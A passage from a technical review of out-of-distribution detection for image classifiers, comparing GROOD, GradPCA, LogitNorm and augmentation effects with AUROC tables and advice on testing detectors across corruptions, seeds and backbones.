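gradient = p_ood × (h − o) / ‖h − o‖

The gradient's length is p_ood, and its direction shows where the image lies relative to the OOD prototype. The final score is the distance from this gradient to the nearest training image's gradient.

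For example, if an image is 4 units from one class prototype and 9 from the OOD prototype, with all other prototypes far away, p_ood is 0.7%. If those distances are 7 and 6, p_ood is 73%. The softmax applies no temperature to the distances, so a network with longer feature vectors tends to give more extreme probabilities.

GROOD's gradient, like GradNorm's, can be computed from the forward pass alone. On CIFAR-10, using only the gradient's size gave a near-OOD AUROC of 89.35%. Adding its direction and the nearest-neighbour search raised this by 1.8 points, to 91.16%.

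The table compares GAIA and GROOD with energy on OpenOOD, with standard deviations over three networks where available.

| Training set | OOD group | Energy | GAIA | GROOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 87.58 ± 0.46 | 85.1 ± 10.2 | 91.16 ± 0.001 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 91.21 ± 0.92 | 92.1 ± 2.9 | 93.8 ± 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.91 ± 0.08 | 70.75 ± 2.11 | 78.9 ± 0.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 79.77 ± 0.61 | 86.2 ± 5.1 | 84.44 ± 0.9 |
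| ImageNet-200 | Near | 82.50 ± 0.05 | 75.1 ± 9.8 | 83.4 ± 0.12 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.86 ± 0.21 | 88.14 ± 1.8 | 92.19 ± 0.12 |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 75.89 | 66.98 | 78.91 |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 89.47 | 90.2 | 94.8 |

GROOD beats energy in seven of the eight rows. GAIA beats it in only three, and its results vary so much between training runs that a result from one network is little help in predicting the result from another. GROOD's standard deviation of 0.001 points on CIFAR-10's near-OOD images is suspiciously small, a twentieth of the next smallest in the table. It may be a fraction rather than a percentage, which would make it 0.1 percentage points.

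GROOD also works on the two torchvision transformers where GradNorm performs very poorly. Its near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs are 76.47% and 90.84% on ViT-B/16, and 76.10% and 88.90% on Swin-T. On far-OOD images, nearest-neighbour distance does almost as well as GROOD with ViT-B/16 and slightly better with Swin-T, so much of GROOD's robustness may come from using distances between features.

The choice of OOD prototype matters more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Replacing the blended prototype with the average of the class prototypes lowers ImageNet near-OOD AUROC from 78.91% to 71.25%, while building the prototype from 100 corrupted CIFAR-100 images raises it to 83.5%. This gain is surprising because the corrupted images come from a different dataset, and it doesn't show how GROOD scores corrupted ImageNet images. A system that should accept blurred photos of dogs might do worse with such a prototype.

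GROOD works best when each class forms a compact cluster. ImageNet classes fit this condition less well: assigning images to the nearest class prototype is 71.38% accurate, against 76.18% for the ordinary classifier. The method must also store and search the gradients of the training images. With an approximate search, it took 130 seconds to process the CIFAR-10 OOD test sets, compared with 434 seconds for nearest-neighbour distance.

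### GradPCA and the direction of the gradient

GradPCA checks whether an image's gradient points in a direction typical of the training classes. In a well-trained classifier, gradients tend to be similar within a class and less similar across classes, a pattern called neural tangent kernel alignment. The gradients from C classes should therefore lie mostly in a space of about C dimensions, even if each gradient has millions of entries.

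Seleznova and colleagues reduce each image's logits to one number and take its gradient with respect to the chosen weights, by default those of the last layer. They average these gradients over the training images of each class. Principal component analysis then finds the main directions in which the class averages differ, and the detector keeps enough of them to explain 99% of the variance. The score is the share of the gradient's length that lies within these directions:

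score = ‖P(g − ḡ)‖ / ‖g − ḡ‖

Here g is the image's gradient, ḡ is the overall average, and P projects onto the retained directions. A centred gradient with a component of 4 inside the space spanned by these directions and 3 outside it has length 5 and scores 0.8. Doubling both components doesn't change the score. A corruption that changes the norm of the image's feature vector can still change the score, because ḡ stays fixed and the centred gradient therefore doesn't scale in proportion to the feature vector.

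For the last layer's weights, this gradient can also be computed from the forward pass alone. The paper describes the single number as the largest logit in one place and the average logit in another. The gradient of the average logit is the penultimate feature vector repeated once for each class and divided by the number of classes, so this version is equivalent to PCA on class-average features. With the largest logit, the feature vector appears only in the entries for the predicted class. Using earlier layers would add information that the final features don't contain.

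The paper also proves a guarantee. If the training distribution's gradients lie exactly in a C-dimensional space, any image with a component outside it must be OOD, provided the gradient changes smoothly. With an estimated space, the guarantee applies when the squared score is below

1 − 2ε / (λ − ε)

where ε bounds the estimation error and λ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the true covariance matrix. If ε is 5% of λ, this limit is 0.89. If ε is a third of λ, the limit is zero and the guarantee never applies. Even when it does apply, it concerns the training distribution rather than the label, so it could correctly flag a foggy dog that the user wants to accept.

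The comparison below shows average AUROCs for several backbones. "Pre-trained" means that the network first learned from ImageNet-21k.

| ID data and backbone | Energy | ReAct | GAIA-A | GAIA-Z | GradPCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNetV2-50, pre-trained | 77.96% | 35.07% | 93.97% | 73.53% | 95.96% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34, from scratch | 90.88% | 89.41% | 96.24% | 97.06% | 92.85% |
| ImageNet, ResNetV2-101, pre-trained | 67.60% | 61.36% | 47.42% | 68.71% | 82.10% |
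| ImageNet, ResNetV2-50, from scratch | 83.85% | 82.48% | 87.85% | 72.72% | 90.22% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16, pre-trained | 90.22% | 90.22% | Not tested | Not tested | 91.42% |

GradPCA is the only method in the table that beats energy on every backbone. Nearest-neighbour distance scored higher on the pre-trained CIFAR-10 network, at 98.95%, but only 61.31% on the ImageNet ResNetV2-50. Seleznova and colleagues suggest that pre-training helps methods that rely on regular structure in the features and hides some of the unusual activity that methods such as GAIA detect.

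The ViT result is only modestly reassuring, because GradPCA leads energy by just 1.2 points and does worse than energy on Textures (86.21% against 87.80%). The network was also pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, as was probably the ViT-B/16 on which GradNorm worked well. The torchvision version, on which GradNorm failed, would be a harder test.

Seleznova and colleagues trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 ten times with different seeds. GradPCA's average AUROC ranged from 86.20% to 89.82%. Results on individual OOD sets varied more. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, GradPCA wrongly accepted between 37% and 65% of SVHN images, depending on the seed.

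The choice of layer can matter even more. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-34, gradients from the third block gave 96.42%, but those from the first gave 44.18%. A different block was best on the pre-trained ResNetV2-50, and the paper recommends choosing layers by experiment.

GradPCA needs labelled training data and can require a lot of memory. The class directions for an ImageNet ResNetV2-50 take up to 7.5 GB, and computing them took about 90 minutes on one graphics processor. Using 10% of the training images gave almost the same AUROC, 90.30% against 90.22%, so users can save much of that time. At test time, GradPCA processed 128 ImageNet images per second, compared with 476 for energy.

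### Changing how the classifier is trained

A different training recipe can improve a detector's results without changing its formula. Zhang and colleagues found that AugMix raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 78.17% to 82.16%, but its far-OOD AUROC only from 95.74% to 96.05%. That 0.31-point far-OOD gain is smaller than the difference between their 95.74% baseline and the 95.1% that ElAraby and colleagues reported for ASH.

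Some other augmentations lowered ASH's AUROC, so more varied training images aren't enough on their own. An augmentation can change the features in ways that conflict with a detector's assumptions. ElAraby and colleagues tested this with manifold mixup, which trains a network on blends of internal activations. On a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 trained this way, ASH had a far-OOD AUROC of 56.0%, compared with 80.58% after ordinary training, and GradNorm scored exactly 50.0% on both OOD groups.

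GROOD's usual OOD prototype is also made of blended activations, which such a network has learned to treat as ordinary inputs. ElAraby and colleagues therefore used the average of the class prototypes instead and got 81.05% on near-OOD and 80.26% on far-OOD images. The change worked, but it required knowing how the network had been trained.

**LogitNorm** changes the loss instead of the images. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, removed ordinary cross-entropy's incentive to keep enlarging the logits of images that the network already classifies correctly. They divided the logit vector f by its Euclidean length before computing the loss:

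normalised logits = f / (τ‖f‖)

The constant τ sets the length of the normalised vector. With ten classes, the true class's normalised logit can exceed the others by at most 1.054/τ. If τ were 1, the network could give the true class at most 24% probability, so τ must be much smaller. A value of 0.04 allows a gap of 26.

Multiplying all the logits by two leaves the LogitNorm loss unchanged, so training mainly adjusts their direction. The scale of the raw logits can still vary, and this affects the energy score. Anyone combining LogitNorm with the energy score should check that familiar images have higher scores than unfamiliar ones.

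Wei and colleagues reported that LogitNorm reduced MSP's average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 50.33% to 8.03%. In OpenOOD, LogitNorm had a near-OOD AUROC of about 92% on CIFAR-10, compared with 88% for MSP after ordinary training. But on CIFAR-100, which has the same image size and ten times as many classes, it had about 78%, compared with 80% for MSP.

### Testing a score before relying on it

No test can cover every unfamiliar image. Seleznova and colleagues prove that, for any detector and any ID data, there is some OOD distribution on which it does no better than guessing. A practitioner can still decide whether the system should accept or flag corrupted images, then test it for failures that researchers have already documented.

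Practitioners should check a score's direction by comparing held-out ID images with several sets of unfamiliar images and looking for AUROCs below 50%. Reversing the sign is risky because it can improve results on one set and worsen them on another. On the pre-trained ImageNet ResNetV2-101, GAIA-A had an AUROC of 60.07% on iNaturalist and 30.96% on Textures. Reversing its sign would raise Textures to 69.04% but lower iNaturalist to 39.93%. If every set is below 50%, the cause may be a coding error, since software libraries use opposite signs for scores with the same name.

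**Practitioners should test each corruption at each severity.** An average hid that ODIN responded in opposite ways to lower contrast and to noise on CIFAR-10-C, and that the Mahalanobis detector went from a reversed ranking to a nearly perfect one as a simulated lens became dirtier. For each combination, they should record the AUROC, the classifier's accuracy and the share of images that pass the threshold. If fog or camera noise will also affect unfamiliar objects, they should corrupt the images of those objects too.

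**Scores should be tested on several seeds and backbones.** GAIA's standard deviation of 10.2 points on CIFAR-10 shows how misleading one training run can be. Someone with a single finished network can test just that network, but should repeat the test after retraining it. Results from another network with the same architecture name aren't enough, because GradNorm gave opposite results on two versions of ViT-B/16.

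The threshold should be chosen without test OOD data, since it needs only held-out ID images. Settings such as ReAct's limit or GradPCA's layers may need some OOD images, but these should be separate from the final test. Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for tuning, and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes that don't appear in the OOD test set. This separation guards against the inflated results that Lee and Kang measured.

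Researchers can tune on the four extra corruption types that Hendrycks and Dietterich provide and keep the standard 15 for testing. Setting the threshold on more ID images also helps. With a 95% threshold, the share of new ID images accepted has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points if the threshold was set on 1,000 images, and about 2.2 points if it was set on 100. These figures include only chance variation between clean images, not shifts in scores caused by fog or noise.
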